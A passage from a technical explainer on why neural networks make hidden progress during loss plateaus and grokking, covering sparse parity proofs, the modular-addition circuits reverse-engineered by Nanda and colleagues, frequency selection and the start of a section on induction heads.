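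These averages are Fourier coefficients of the majority function. Any function of $n$ bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, much as a sound can be written as a sum of pure tones, and the coefficients are the weights in that sum. Barak and colleagues say that a function has a Fourier gap at $S$ if its coefficients for sets with one element of $S$ removed are all larger in size than those for sets with one element added. For the majority function and even $k$, the ratio between the two is

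$$\frac{n-k}{k-1}.$$

(For odd $k$ both are zero by symmetry, and the neuron needs an added constant, called a bias, to break the tie.)

With $n=51$ and $k=4$, the ratio is about 16, but even the gradient for a relevant weight is only about 0.0011. The random error in a batch of $B$ examples is about $0.7/\sqrt{B}$, so it takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the error to the size of that gradient. In general, the number of examples needed to identify the relevant bits grows as $n^{k-1}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

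A single ReLU neuron can find the relevant bits but cannot compute their parity. A second layer can compute it by combining several neurons that respond to the sum of the relevant bits and switch on at different values. This works because the parity depends only on that sum and zigzags between $+1$ and $-1$ as the sum changes. Barak and colleagues use this to prove that a network with one hidden layer learns any parity with an even number $k$ of relevant bits, if $n$ is odd and large enough. The required width doesn't depend on $n$.

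The training in this proof is very different from that in the experiments, though. The batch contains on the order of $n^k$ examples, enough for one step to reveal the relevant bits. That step also erases the starting weights, and the hidden layer then stays fixed while the output layer learns. The theorem shows that the gradient identifies the relevant bits from the start, but the hidden layer does all its learning in one step, so there is no plateau during which it could gradually improve.

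### Weight movement as a progress measure

With ordinary batches, one gradient is mostly noise, and the signal has to build up over many steps. For example, with $n=51$, $k=4$ and batches of 32, if the average gradient kept its initial value, the signal would move each relevant weight by $0.0011\,t$ after $t$ steps (in units of the learning rate), while the noise would move every weight by about $0.12\sqrt{t}$. The noise would be about 100 times larger after one step, but the signal would grow faster and equal it after about 12,000 steps.

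This is the reasoning behind Barak and colleagues' progress measure, the largest weight change since the start of training:

$$\rho_t = \max_i\,|w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

When the weights only wander randomly, the largest weight change grows roughly as the square root of time. A steady drift in the relevant weights makes it grow faster. During the plateau, the largest change clearly departed from the random pattern. The loss began to fall visibly only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

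Barak and colleagues don't treat the measure as proof of the Fourier gap. By their definition, even a program that tries all the sets in a fixed order has a progress measure, the number of sets it has tried. The weight movement is evidence against a memoryless search, in which the network's state would contain no information about how much longer the search will take. They did not test whether moving the weights further in the same direction would make the network learn sooner.

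The assumption of a constant gradient also fails in longer runs. For larger $n$, the learning time grew faster than the power law fitted to small $n$. Barak and colleagues suspect that this happens because the weights drift, so each gradient is computed on a slightly different network. The drift can also help, as in a single neuron with a sine activation, where the Fourier gap grew during training. Their theory does not explain this growth.

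### A network with a solvable training curve

To prove something about the plateau itself, Barak and colleagues designed a network that they call a disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the $n$ inputs into $k$ blocks of equal size, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the $k$ sums together:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \big(w_i \cdot x_{P_i}\big),$$

where $x_{P_i}$ are the bits in block $i$ and $w_i$ their weights. They also assume that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. The network still has to find out which one.

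Let $v_i$ be the weight on the relevant bit of block $i$. The bits are independent, so averaging the product of the label and the output removes every term with an irrelevant bit. The correlation loss is exactly

$$L = -\,v_1 v_2 \cdots v_k.$$

The irrelevant weights do not appear in it. Their gradient is zero, and they stay where they started. In the limit of very small steps, with gradients averaged over all inputs, each relevant weight obeys

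$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j\neq i} v_j.$$

A relevant weight therefore grows faster when the other relevant weights are larger. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones remain equal to one another, and their common value $w$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}, \qquad w(t) = \big(1-(k-2)\,t\big)^{-1/(k-2)} \quad\text{for } k\ge 3.$$

The weight grows slowly at first and reaches infinity at time $T = 1/(k-2)$. By then the error is zero, so $T$ serves as the total training time. Rearranging the solution gives the share of that time that has passed when the relevant weights reach a value $w$:

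$$\frac{t}{T} = 1 - \frac{1}{w^{k-2}}.$$

The growth also has to show up in the error. The irrelevant bits of a block add up to random noise. If the noise is smaller than $w$, the relevant bit decides the sign of the block's sum. If the noise is larger, the sign is right only half the time. The network gives the correct answer for certain when the relevant bit wins in all $k$ blocks, and it is otherwise reduced to a coin flip. If $p$ is the chance that the relevant bit wins in one block, then

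$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,p^k.$$

Raising $p$ to the power $k$ keeps the accuracy near 50% until $p$ is substantial. For $p$ to be substantial, $w$ has to be comparable to the noise, which is about $\sqrt{n'}$ for blocks of $n'$ bits. A weight that starts at 1 and accelerates spends nearly all its time getting there. Barak and colleagues prove that for $k\ge3$ the share of the time that passes before the error first drops to 49% is at least

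$$1 - O\big((n')^{\,1-k/2}\big),$$

which approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. They also prove a version of this for random Gaussian starting weights, on the condition that the product of the relevant weights is positive at the start, which happens half the time.

### Four blocks of 101 bits

Take $k=4$ and blocks of 101 bits, 404 in all, with every weight starting at 1. Each block has 100 irrelevant bits, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Approximating it by a bell curve gives

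$$\text{accuracy} \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{w}{10}\right) - 1\right)^4,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The share of the time that has passed is $1-1/w^2$.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight $w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.00% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.01% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.03% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 50.2% |
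| 95.8% | 4.9 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 91.5% |
| 99.87% | 28 | 99% |

The error first falls below 49% after about 96% of the time and below 1% after about 99.9%. If we count the coin flips exactly instead of using the bell curve, the error first falls below 49% at $w=4$, after 93.75% of the time, and the 1% crossing does not change.

Both the scoring and the acceleration contribute to this shape. If the weight rose from 1 to 28 at a constant speed, scoring by sign would still produce a plateau, but a short one. The error would drop below 49% after 14% of the rise, then fall gradually over the remaining 86%. The jump comes so late and so abruptly because the weight grows at a rate equal to its own cube. This rule stays the same throughout the run. Whether accelerating growth under a fixed rule could be a bifurcation is a separate question.

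The theorem is about the error, although Barak and colleagues call their result a loss plateau. The correlation loss here is $-w^4$, which goes from $-1$ to $-16$ during the first three quarters of the run. It looks flat only next to the enormous values it reaches at the end. The flat curves in their experiments came from other loss functions, mainly the hinge loss, which stops decreasing once an output has the right sign and is large enough.

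"Almost all the time" is also accurate only for long blocks or a large $k$. With $k=3$ and blocks of 101 bits, the error first drops to 49% after about 71% of the time. With $k=4$ and blocks of 1,001 bits, it first does so after about 99.6%. Starting all weights at 0.1 instead of 1 makes training take a hundred times longer when $k=4$ but leaves the percentages the same, because the accuracy depends only on the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights.

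Another theorem covers training with a specially chosen learning rate and random batches of any size, even a single example. It guarantees low error after on the order of $(n')^{2k-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, so noise need not destroy the drift. The guarantee is very loose, however. For the example above, the bound is more than $10^{17}$ steps, while there are only about $10^8$ possible sets of relevant bits.

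### Exceptions to the plateau

Some networks learn parity without a plateau. When Barak and colleagues trained wide networks whose hidden neurons raise their weighted sum to the $k$th power, the error began to fall immediately, at a roughly constant rate. It fell faster with more neurons and with larger batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at all batch sizes. Barak and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it means that the task's difficulty alone does not force progress to be hidden.

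Learning many tasks at once can hide the jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a network trained on many sparse parity tasks, some more frequent than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times. The weighted average of the losses fell much more smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on one task.

Parity also produces grokking when the dataset is limited. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU neurons repeatedly on the same examples. With many examples, performance on unseen inputs kept up with training performance. With too few, the network never generalized, and with an intermediate number it generalized only after a long delay. More weight decay let it generalize from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning at all.

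*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports the same delay on parity tasks where 2 of 400 bits matter, 3 of 100, and 4 of 50. The test error stagnated for a long time before the network grokked under ordinary gradient descent, but not when only the hidden layer's gradient was modified. The proof for the disjoint-PolyNet does not cover this kind of plateau, because it averages over all possible inputs, which rules out memorization.

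Depth also complicates the account. A hidden layer whose neurons square their input gets no signal about a parity of four bits if it trains alone. But when Barak and colleagues trained all the layers of such three-layer networks together, on up to 30 bits, every run succeeded within 20,000 steps. The layers above evidently give the first layer a signal it lacks on its own.

### How much depends on the starting weights

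The exact formula for the Fourier gap requires starting weights of equal size, which makes the neuron a plain majority vote. Most networks start from Gaussian weights, which make some votes count more than others. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that this makes a large difference when many bits are relevant. For the plain majority vote, the largest coefficients shrink only as a power of the number of bits in the product. For Gaussian weights, the average squared coefficient is less than

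$$6\,e^{-k/4},$$

and so decreases exponentially with $k$.

Shoshani and Shamir use this to prove that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise fails to learn large parities with a standard ReLU network, even though a network with $k+1$ hidden neurons could represent them. The gradients are so small that the weights move almost at random. In that setting, the network makes no useful progress during the plateau, and training longer would not help unless the training were exponentially long.

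This doesn't contradict the experiments. A squared coefficient of this kind can never exceed $1/4$, so the bound is trivial until $k$ reaches 13, and the main experiments stopped at 4. For small cases, Barak and colleagues computed the gaps by going through all inputs. With 15 bits and random uniform or Gaussian weights, a fair share of neurons had a gap comparable to that of the majority vote, under a slightly relaxed definition that requires only that at least one relevant bit stand out from all the irrelevant ones. Their paper leaves open the problem of proving that such gaps exist in general.

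### Later work on loss plateaus

Newer proofs cover more typical networks, on other tasks. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose weights all train at the same time. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on only a few directions of the input, just as a parity depends on only a few bits. Unlike the disjoint-PolyNet theorem, the result concerns a plateau in the loss itself.

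Kumar measures progress in two ways. The first is an alignment score, which compares the target's directions with the directions the network's output is most sensitive to. The direction the network captures worst determines the score, so the score is high only if the network has found all the target's directions. The second is a refit that does not affect training. Kumar freezes the hidden layer at a given moment and computes how well the best new output layer could do, with a fixed limit on the size of its weights.

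Under the theorem's conditions, the alignment score rises from at most 0.25 to at least 0.75 while the loss stays close to 1, the value for a network that always outputs zero. Over the same period, the refit error falls by more than 0.399 from almost 1. The network's own loss drops later in the same run. Weights can move a long way without becoming more useful, so the fall in refit error is evidence of progress that weight movement alone would not provide.

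The loss stays flat because the weights start out extremely small. Shrinking all the weights and biases of such a network by a factor of 1,000 shrinks its output by a factor of a million. The weights can turn toward the right directions while the output is still too small to affect the loss. The theorem may require exponentially small starting weights. It also assumes exact gradients averaged over all inputs, so it does not establish how many examples a real network would need. Kumar also ran simulations with larger starting weights and targets that the theorem does not cover. For one of them, the average alignment over 50 runs rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 steps and the refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1.

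*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a series of such plateaus in networks without nonlinearities. During each plateau, the network stays near a saddle and its output appears constant while the next component of the solution grows from a tiny size. The plateau's length is proportional to the logarithm of one over that size. The equation $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$ gives the same logarithmic dependence for $k=2$, where growth is exponential. For larger $k$, the length is much more sensitive to the starting size because the relative growth rate of $w$ shrinks near zero.

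These proofs track the hidden quantity but don't show what changing it would do. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this in a small transformer that learned to add neighboring numbers modulo 17. Their progress measure was the share of the network's attention that went to the numbers needed for each answer. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, much of it while the loss was barely falling. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention to the right positions by 10 from the first step, and the plateau lasted longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

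They also copied the attention and embedding weights (the embeddings turn each input into a list of numbers) from a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared. When they copied only the embeddings, or only the layers that process the attention output, a long plateau remained.

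## Modular addition: progress measured inside a reverse-engineered network

For sparse parity, researchers could derive which weights had to grow. Nanda and colleagues had no such theory for modular addition, so they reverse-engineered a trained network to find out how it adds. They then measured how far that method had developed in versions of the same network from earlier in training.

### Grokking on arithmetic tables

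Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables of operations on pairs of numbers, such as addition or division modulo 97. Each number was represented by a separate symbol that carried no information about its digits or order, so a network could learn about it only from the equations in which it appeared. The networks were trained on part of each table and tested on the rest.

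The network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team at OpenAI found the effect after accidentally letting a small network train far longer than usual.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In a task on combining permutations of five objects, the networks needed at least about a quarter of the table to generalize, and near that limit, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The networks never generalized on some operations. With $x^3+xy^2+y$, they only memorized the training data, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

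Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training. It was not strictly necessary, since the million-step run had none. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks needed regularization. They suspect that in runs without weight decay, sudden optimizer instabilities called slingshots can act as a hidden form of regularization.

### Addition as rotation

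Nanda and colleagues' main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on about 3,830 sums for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch was one pass over the training data, made in a single step.

The trained network represents numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. At frequency $k$, each unit is $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding the angles of $a$ and $b$ gives the angle of $a+b$, and multiples of 113 drop out because they are whole turns.

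For example, $50+80$ is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 comes to six full turns and 70.1 degrees, and 80 comes to nine full turns and 328.1 degrees. The remainders add up to 398.2 degrees, which is 38.2 degrees past a full turn. The number 17 comes to two full turns and 38.2 degrees, so it has the same angle.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. Its embedding supplies these for $a$ and $b$, and the attention heads and neurons multiply them and combine the products. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, they compute

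$$\cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y = \cos(x+y)$$

and the matching expression for the sine. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$, which gives the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} A_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

with positive weights $A_k$. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the difference of 8 between 25 and 17 is 112/113 of a turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the right answer 17 scores 1. At frequency 35, however, 25 gets almost the lowest possible score. The table shows the scores when all five frequencies have equal weight.

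| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The right answer, 17, scores 5, and its neighbor 18 scores −1.97. The next-highest scores are 2.59, for 33 and 1, which are each 16 away from 17. The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so making the waves larger can bring the probability of 17 arbitrarily close to 1. Multiplying each wave by 7 would put more than 99.9999% of the probability on 17.

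Power and colleagues' plots already contained a hint of this method. In a plot of the output weights of a network trained on addition modulo 97, the numbers formed a ring, with each step adding 8. A circle of frequency 12 would have this property, because adding 8 at that frequency moves a number 96/97 of a turn, to the position next to where it started.

### Replacing and deleting parts of the network

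The weights of the trained network show the pattern. Only six frequencies have noticeable strength in the embedding, and the later layers use five of them. The weights from the neurons to the scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Less than 0.55% of their total size falls outside these directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

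To test whether the patterns in the weights were a by-product of the network using some other method, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured its loss again.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 0.00000012 |
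| Delete the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Deleting everything except those directions lowers the loss, so whatever the network computes outside the five frequencies is mostly noise by the end of training.

Four other networks with the same design but different starting weights each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. Deleting those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the others lowered it. Few explanations of a trained network have such direct support. In a review attached to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda says that people often overrate the work, and that a small model trained on a clean algorithmic task was unusually easy to reverse-engineer.

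### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the method, one can ask of any earlier version of the network how much of it is already in place. For each candidate answer $c$, the scores for all pairs of inputs form a table of 113 by 113 numbers, $F_c(a,b)$. Such a table is a sum of 12,769 waves in $a$ and $b$. Each of the five frequencies accounts for four waves that matter here, the products of $\cos(w_k a)$ or $\sin(w_k a)$ with $\cos(w_k b)$ or $\sin(w_k b)$. From these one can build $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Let $K_c$ be the sum of all 20 and $M_c$ the constant term. Then

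$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \text{loss of the scores } M_c + K_c,$$

$$L_{\text{excluded}} = \text{loss of the scores } F_c - K_c \text{ on the training sums.}$$

Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the waves it ends up using. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training sums with those waves removed.

Excluded loss is informative only on training data, where the network can get a sum right either by using the waves or by recalling a memorized answer. There is no particular reason for a memorized table to be concentrated in 20 of the 12,769 waves. If its strength is spread evenly, deleting those 20 removes only 0.16% of it (measured by squared size), and the loss stays low. If the network relies on the 20 waves, the same deletion ruins its answers. The network has no memorized answers for unseen sums, so without the waves it would do badly on them at every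 stage of training, and the loss would not show when one method replaced the other.

Both measures depend on knowing the finished circuit, so one could object that they describe a pattern found afterwards. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that deletes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. This version doesn't require knowing the five frequencies, though it still requires knowing that the network adds with waves. Later studies still use these measures. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) applies accuracy versions of them at moduli 113, 149 and 197. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts them to a task whose correct rule is a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, which is easy because the rule is known in advance.

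### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | flat | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

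During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss. Deleting the waves doesn't hurt the network's performance, so it must be getting the training sums right without them.

The excluded loss rises in the second phase, which means that the network comes to depend on the waves for sums it could already do without them. The sum of its squared weights falls at the same time. This suggests that weight decay drives the switch from a memorized table to the wave method, since the wave method gives the same answers with smaller weights. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise.

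The gradient must have kept restoring much of the memorized table for most of those 8,000 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that no gradient restores therefore halves about every 700 steps and would be some 3,000 times smaller after 8,000.

Four more runs with different starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. Networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalized immediately, and some researchers have looked for a phase transition in this dependence on the training fraction. The modulus also matters. The network needed a weight decay of 5 to generalize at modulus 53, but it generalized immediately at modulus 401, where 30% of the table is many more sums.

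### Why accuracy jumps last

By epoch 9,400 the network has a working method for adding any two numbers, yet it gets most unseen sums wrong. Its scores combine contributions from the waves and the memorized table, which agree on the training sums. The table has no entry for an unseen sum, and the weights that encode the table produce more or less arbitrary scores.

A direct check supports this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the scores, accuracy rose earlier in training than it did for the full network. The network could already add by then, but what remained of its memorization obscured the answer.

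To estimate the effect of removing the noise, suppose the waves give the right answer the same lead over all 112 wrong ones, and memorization adds independent Gaussian noise to each score. If the noise's standard deviation equals the lead, the network is right about 8% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 31% if the noise is half as large and about 91% if it is a quarter as large. Cleanup can therefore raise accuracy from near zero to nearly perfect without any improvement in the waves. In this model, the jump is a threshold crossing, and the latent variable is the ratio of the lead to the noise's standard deviation.

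The test loss changes suddenly as well as the accuracy, and the squared weights fall much faster than before. Nanda and colleagues suggest a feedback effect, which they label as speculation. While the network relies on the memorized table, the gradient that maintains the table balances the weight decay. As the waves take over the training sums, that gradient weakens and decay removes the table. The faster the waves improve, the faster the table disappears. If this is right, part of the abruptness is in the weights themselves. The measurements do not show whether any equilibrium loses its stability.

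### Internal measures that also change abruptly

Some internal measures start changing at a different rate when the network's behavior jumps. The restricted loss declines throughout circuit formation, with an inflection where grokking begins. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the weights' strength is distributed over the frequencies. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few hold nearly all the strength. It stays fairly flat during memorization, rises slowly during circuit formation and rises sharply during cleanup. A researcher who tracked only the Gini coefficient would conclude that the network's internals change about as suddenly as its behavior.

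The claim of gradual hidden progress thus rests mainly on the excluded loss and the early part of the restricted loss. Neither predicts when the jump will happen, and Nanda and colleagues say they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict it.

Such predictions exist for simpler models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reviews solvable cases in which the time to grokking can be derived from the amount of data, the regularization and the geometry of the problem. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) solves another case, including the delay that occurs without weight decay. In that model, the useful weight can be close to its final value while leftover contributions from irrelevant inputs still reduce test accuracy. These contributions play a role similar to that of the memorized table in the transformer.

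*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that in networks that do modular arithmetic, a measure of the loss's curvature rises 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Preventing the weights from moving in the associated directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. Such a warning helps narrow down when generalization will occur but does not explain why it occurs then. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) states that no earlier account offers a single quantity that precedes the jump under intervention, predicts it with known accuracy and has a stable threshold across tasks and runs. It proposes spectral entropy for this role.

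### Features that improve while the training loss stays level

In Nanda and colleagues' run, the training loss was already very small when the circuit formed, so it could fall only slightly further. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) produced the same kind of hidden progress at a training loss well above zero. A network can classify every training example correctly and still have a substantial loss if its predictions are not confident.

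They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 768 sums for training and 193 for testing. Before starting these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000, so that they could not pick a favorable stretch afterwards. Throughout this stretch, every network got all the training sums right. The loss stayed between about 1.5 and 1.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of 20 to 23% for the correct answer, and varied by less than 8% in each run. Meanwhile, accuracy on the test sums rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

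Two measures tracked the hidden layer during training. The Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the neurons' activity that depends only on the sum $a+b$ modulo 31. It rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. An ideal network of a closely related type reaches only 0.4, because squaring a sum of waves also creates terms in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$. The other measure is a refit, as in *Awakening of the Buddha*. A new output layer was computed from the training sums alone and tested on the unseen ones. The refit reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500 in every run. The networks' own output layers first reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

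*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the jump in grokking as the moment when the output layer can use the learned structure. These 20 runs fit that description, since the hidden layer supported correct answers more than 3,000 updates before the network produced them. The order was reversed in 30 runs of one- and two-layer transformers at moduli 89 and 113, where the ordinary refit reached 50% accuracy after the network did.

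The level training loss also depends on an unusual optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length, so the weights can keep moving even when the gradient is small. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a more ordinary step direction in deeper networks, the networks still generalized, but their training loss kept falling while they did. With one hidden layer and moduli of 47 or more, networks still got some training sums wrong during the period examined.

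They also prove that the combination is possible. In one theorem, the training loss stays within 0.0201 of the value for blind guessing and every training sum is correct throughout, while accuracy on unseen sums rises from zero to 100%. Another theorem covers randomly chosen training sums and a loss arbitrarily close to zero. In that case, the refit succeeds from the first update, while the network itself fails until the end. Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and it is unproved whether a network with random starting weights ever reaches weights like these.

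### Grokking without gradient descent

The account of cleanup relies on weight decay gradually removing a memorized table. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found grokking on modular arithmetic in a system that uses neither weight decay nor gradient descent. Their system builds on kernel machines, which answer a new question by weighting stored training examples according to their similarity to it. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity, so it cannot learn new features.

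Mallinar and colleagues updated the machine's measure of similarity in rounds. In each round, they fit the machine to the training data with zero loss, measured which input directions its predictions were most sensitive to, and stretched the inputs along those directions before the next fit. With a modulus of 61, the test loss did not change for about eight rounds and accuracy stayed near zero. Then both improved sharply until accuracy reached 100%. The loss on the correct answer alone showed the same pattern, so the plateau did not come from averaging over 61 outputs.

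The matrix that stores the sensitivities was changing from the start. Its final form contains a circulant block, where each row is the row above shifted by one place, so each entry depends only on the difference between two numbers modulo 61. The matrix's distance from this form shrank almost linearly during the first ten rounds, most of which fell on the plateau. Ten rounds are too few to judge smoothness well, but the trend is clear. Two-layer neural networks showed a similar trend over five to ten epochs.

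Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether this structure helps. They gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed by a randomly chosen circulant matrix, and it learned modular arithmetic without any rounds of feature learning. Neural networks benefited too. Trained on 17.5% of the table, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on transformed inputs but had still not reached it after 3,000 epochs on ordinary ones.

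The circulant structure is closely related to the transformer's method. A circulant matrix rescales waves without mixing frequencies, so it gives a kernel machine access to the same angles the transformer uses. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with certain circulant features, trained on the complete table, carries out subtraction by multiplying waves. Their proof does not cover training on part of the table, which is when grokking happens.

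These results suggest that cleanup is not the only way a gradually improving representation can produce a late jump. In the transformer, the jump comes when weight decay removes the memorized part. The kernel machines have no comparable part to remove, but their features still improve steadily before their predictions do.

### How the frequencies are chosen

The five frequencies differ from one run to the next, and a theory of hidden progress should explain where they come from. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, treat the choice as a race inside each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For one of them, let $\alpha$ be its strength in the weights that lead into the neuron, $\beta$ its strength in the weights that lead out, and $D$ the mismatch in phase between the two. As long as all weights are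 small and the network trains on the full table, the strengths grow approximately as

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

where $p$ is the modulus. The mismatch shrinks toward zero, and faster when the strengths are large. A frequency with a small mismatch therefore grows sooner, and growth reduces its mismatch further.

Frequencies do not interfere with one another at this stage, but small initial differences between them grow large. Suppose the phases match and $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, the same kind of accelerating growth as in the parity network with three relevant bits. If $\beta$ starts at 0.011 for one frequency and 0.010 for another, the second has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. He and colleagues call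 this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

They prove the result for neurons that square their input, and they see the same pattern in networks with ReLU neurons. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with a single neuron can end up with a mixture of frequencies, so the training dynamics do not guarantee a single frequency per neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that analyses which begin by splitting the weights into waves already assume that waves matter. It instead starts from the distribution of the training examples and derives the preference for waves from the leading terms of the gradient.

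A race within each neuron also does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 possible frequencies. The network in He and colleagues' study had 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, and its neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even coverage for a broader class of tasks. The number of frequencies a network uses seems to depend on the details of training. At modulus 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained with the standard way of computing gradients needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 for those trained with another learning rule. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) found that an added penalty led about ten neurons to specialize in each of 48 frequencies,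 while neurons in the network without the penalty had no clear preference.

The data can also influence which frequencies a network learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a network whose inputs were built from three waves of different strengths, which it learned in order from strongest to weakest. When every number is a separate symbol, the inputs contain all frequencies equally, so differences in strength cannot determine the choice, but the order of the examples can. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), with a modulus of 9,973 and training examples sorted in strides of 99, a network settled on frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to a whole number. With a fixed random order, it first settled on frequency 2,205 and later gave more weight to another.

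He and colleagues' account of grokking also puts the start of the hidden progress earlier. They trained on 75% of the table at modulus 23, with a weight decay of 2. While the network memorized, the frequencies inside each neuron were already growing at different rates, so the memorized solution was a distorted version of the wave method. The test loss then fell sharply while the weights as a whole were still growing and weight decay was removing the weaker frequencies. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy slowly approached 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' run, by contrast, the squared weights fell both before and during the jump, and the excluded loss showed no reliance on the final waves before epoch 1,400. The two studies used different networks and settings, but also different measures. Excluded loss detects a wave only once the network's answers depend on it, whereas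 He and colleagues could see one frequency outgrow the others in the weights before that.

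## Induction heads: observing and intervening on circuit formation

Induction heads form in ordinary language models as well as in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Researchers have recorded when they appear, changed the architecture so that they appear earlier, and supplied parts of the circuit ready-made to see how quickly a network learns the rest. With these interventions, researchers can test which parts of the circuit delay the jump, which measurements of an undisturbed training run can only suggest.

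### Matching and copying in two layers

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. For each position, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more weight the head puts on that earlier position. The weights sum to 1, and the head passes the weighted average of the values to the later position.

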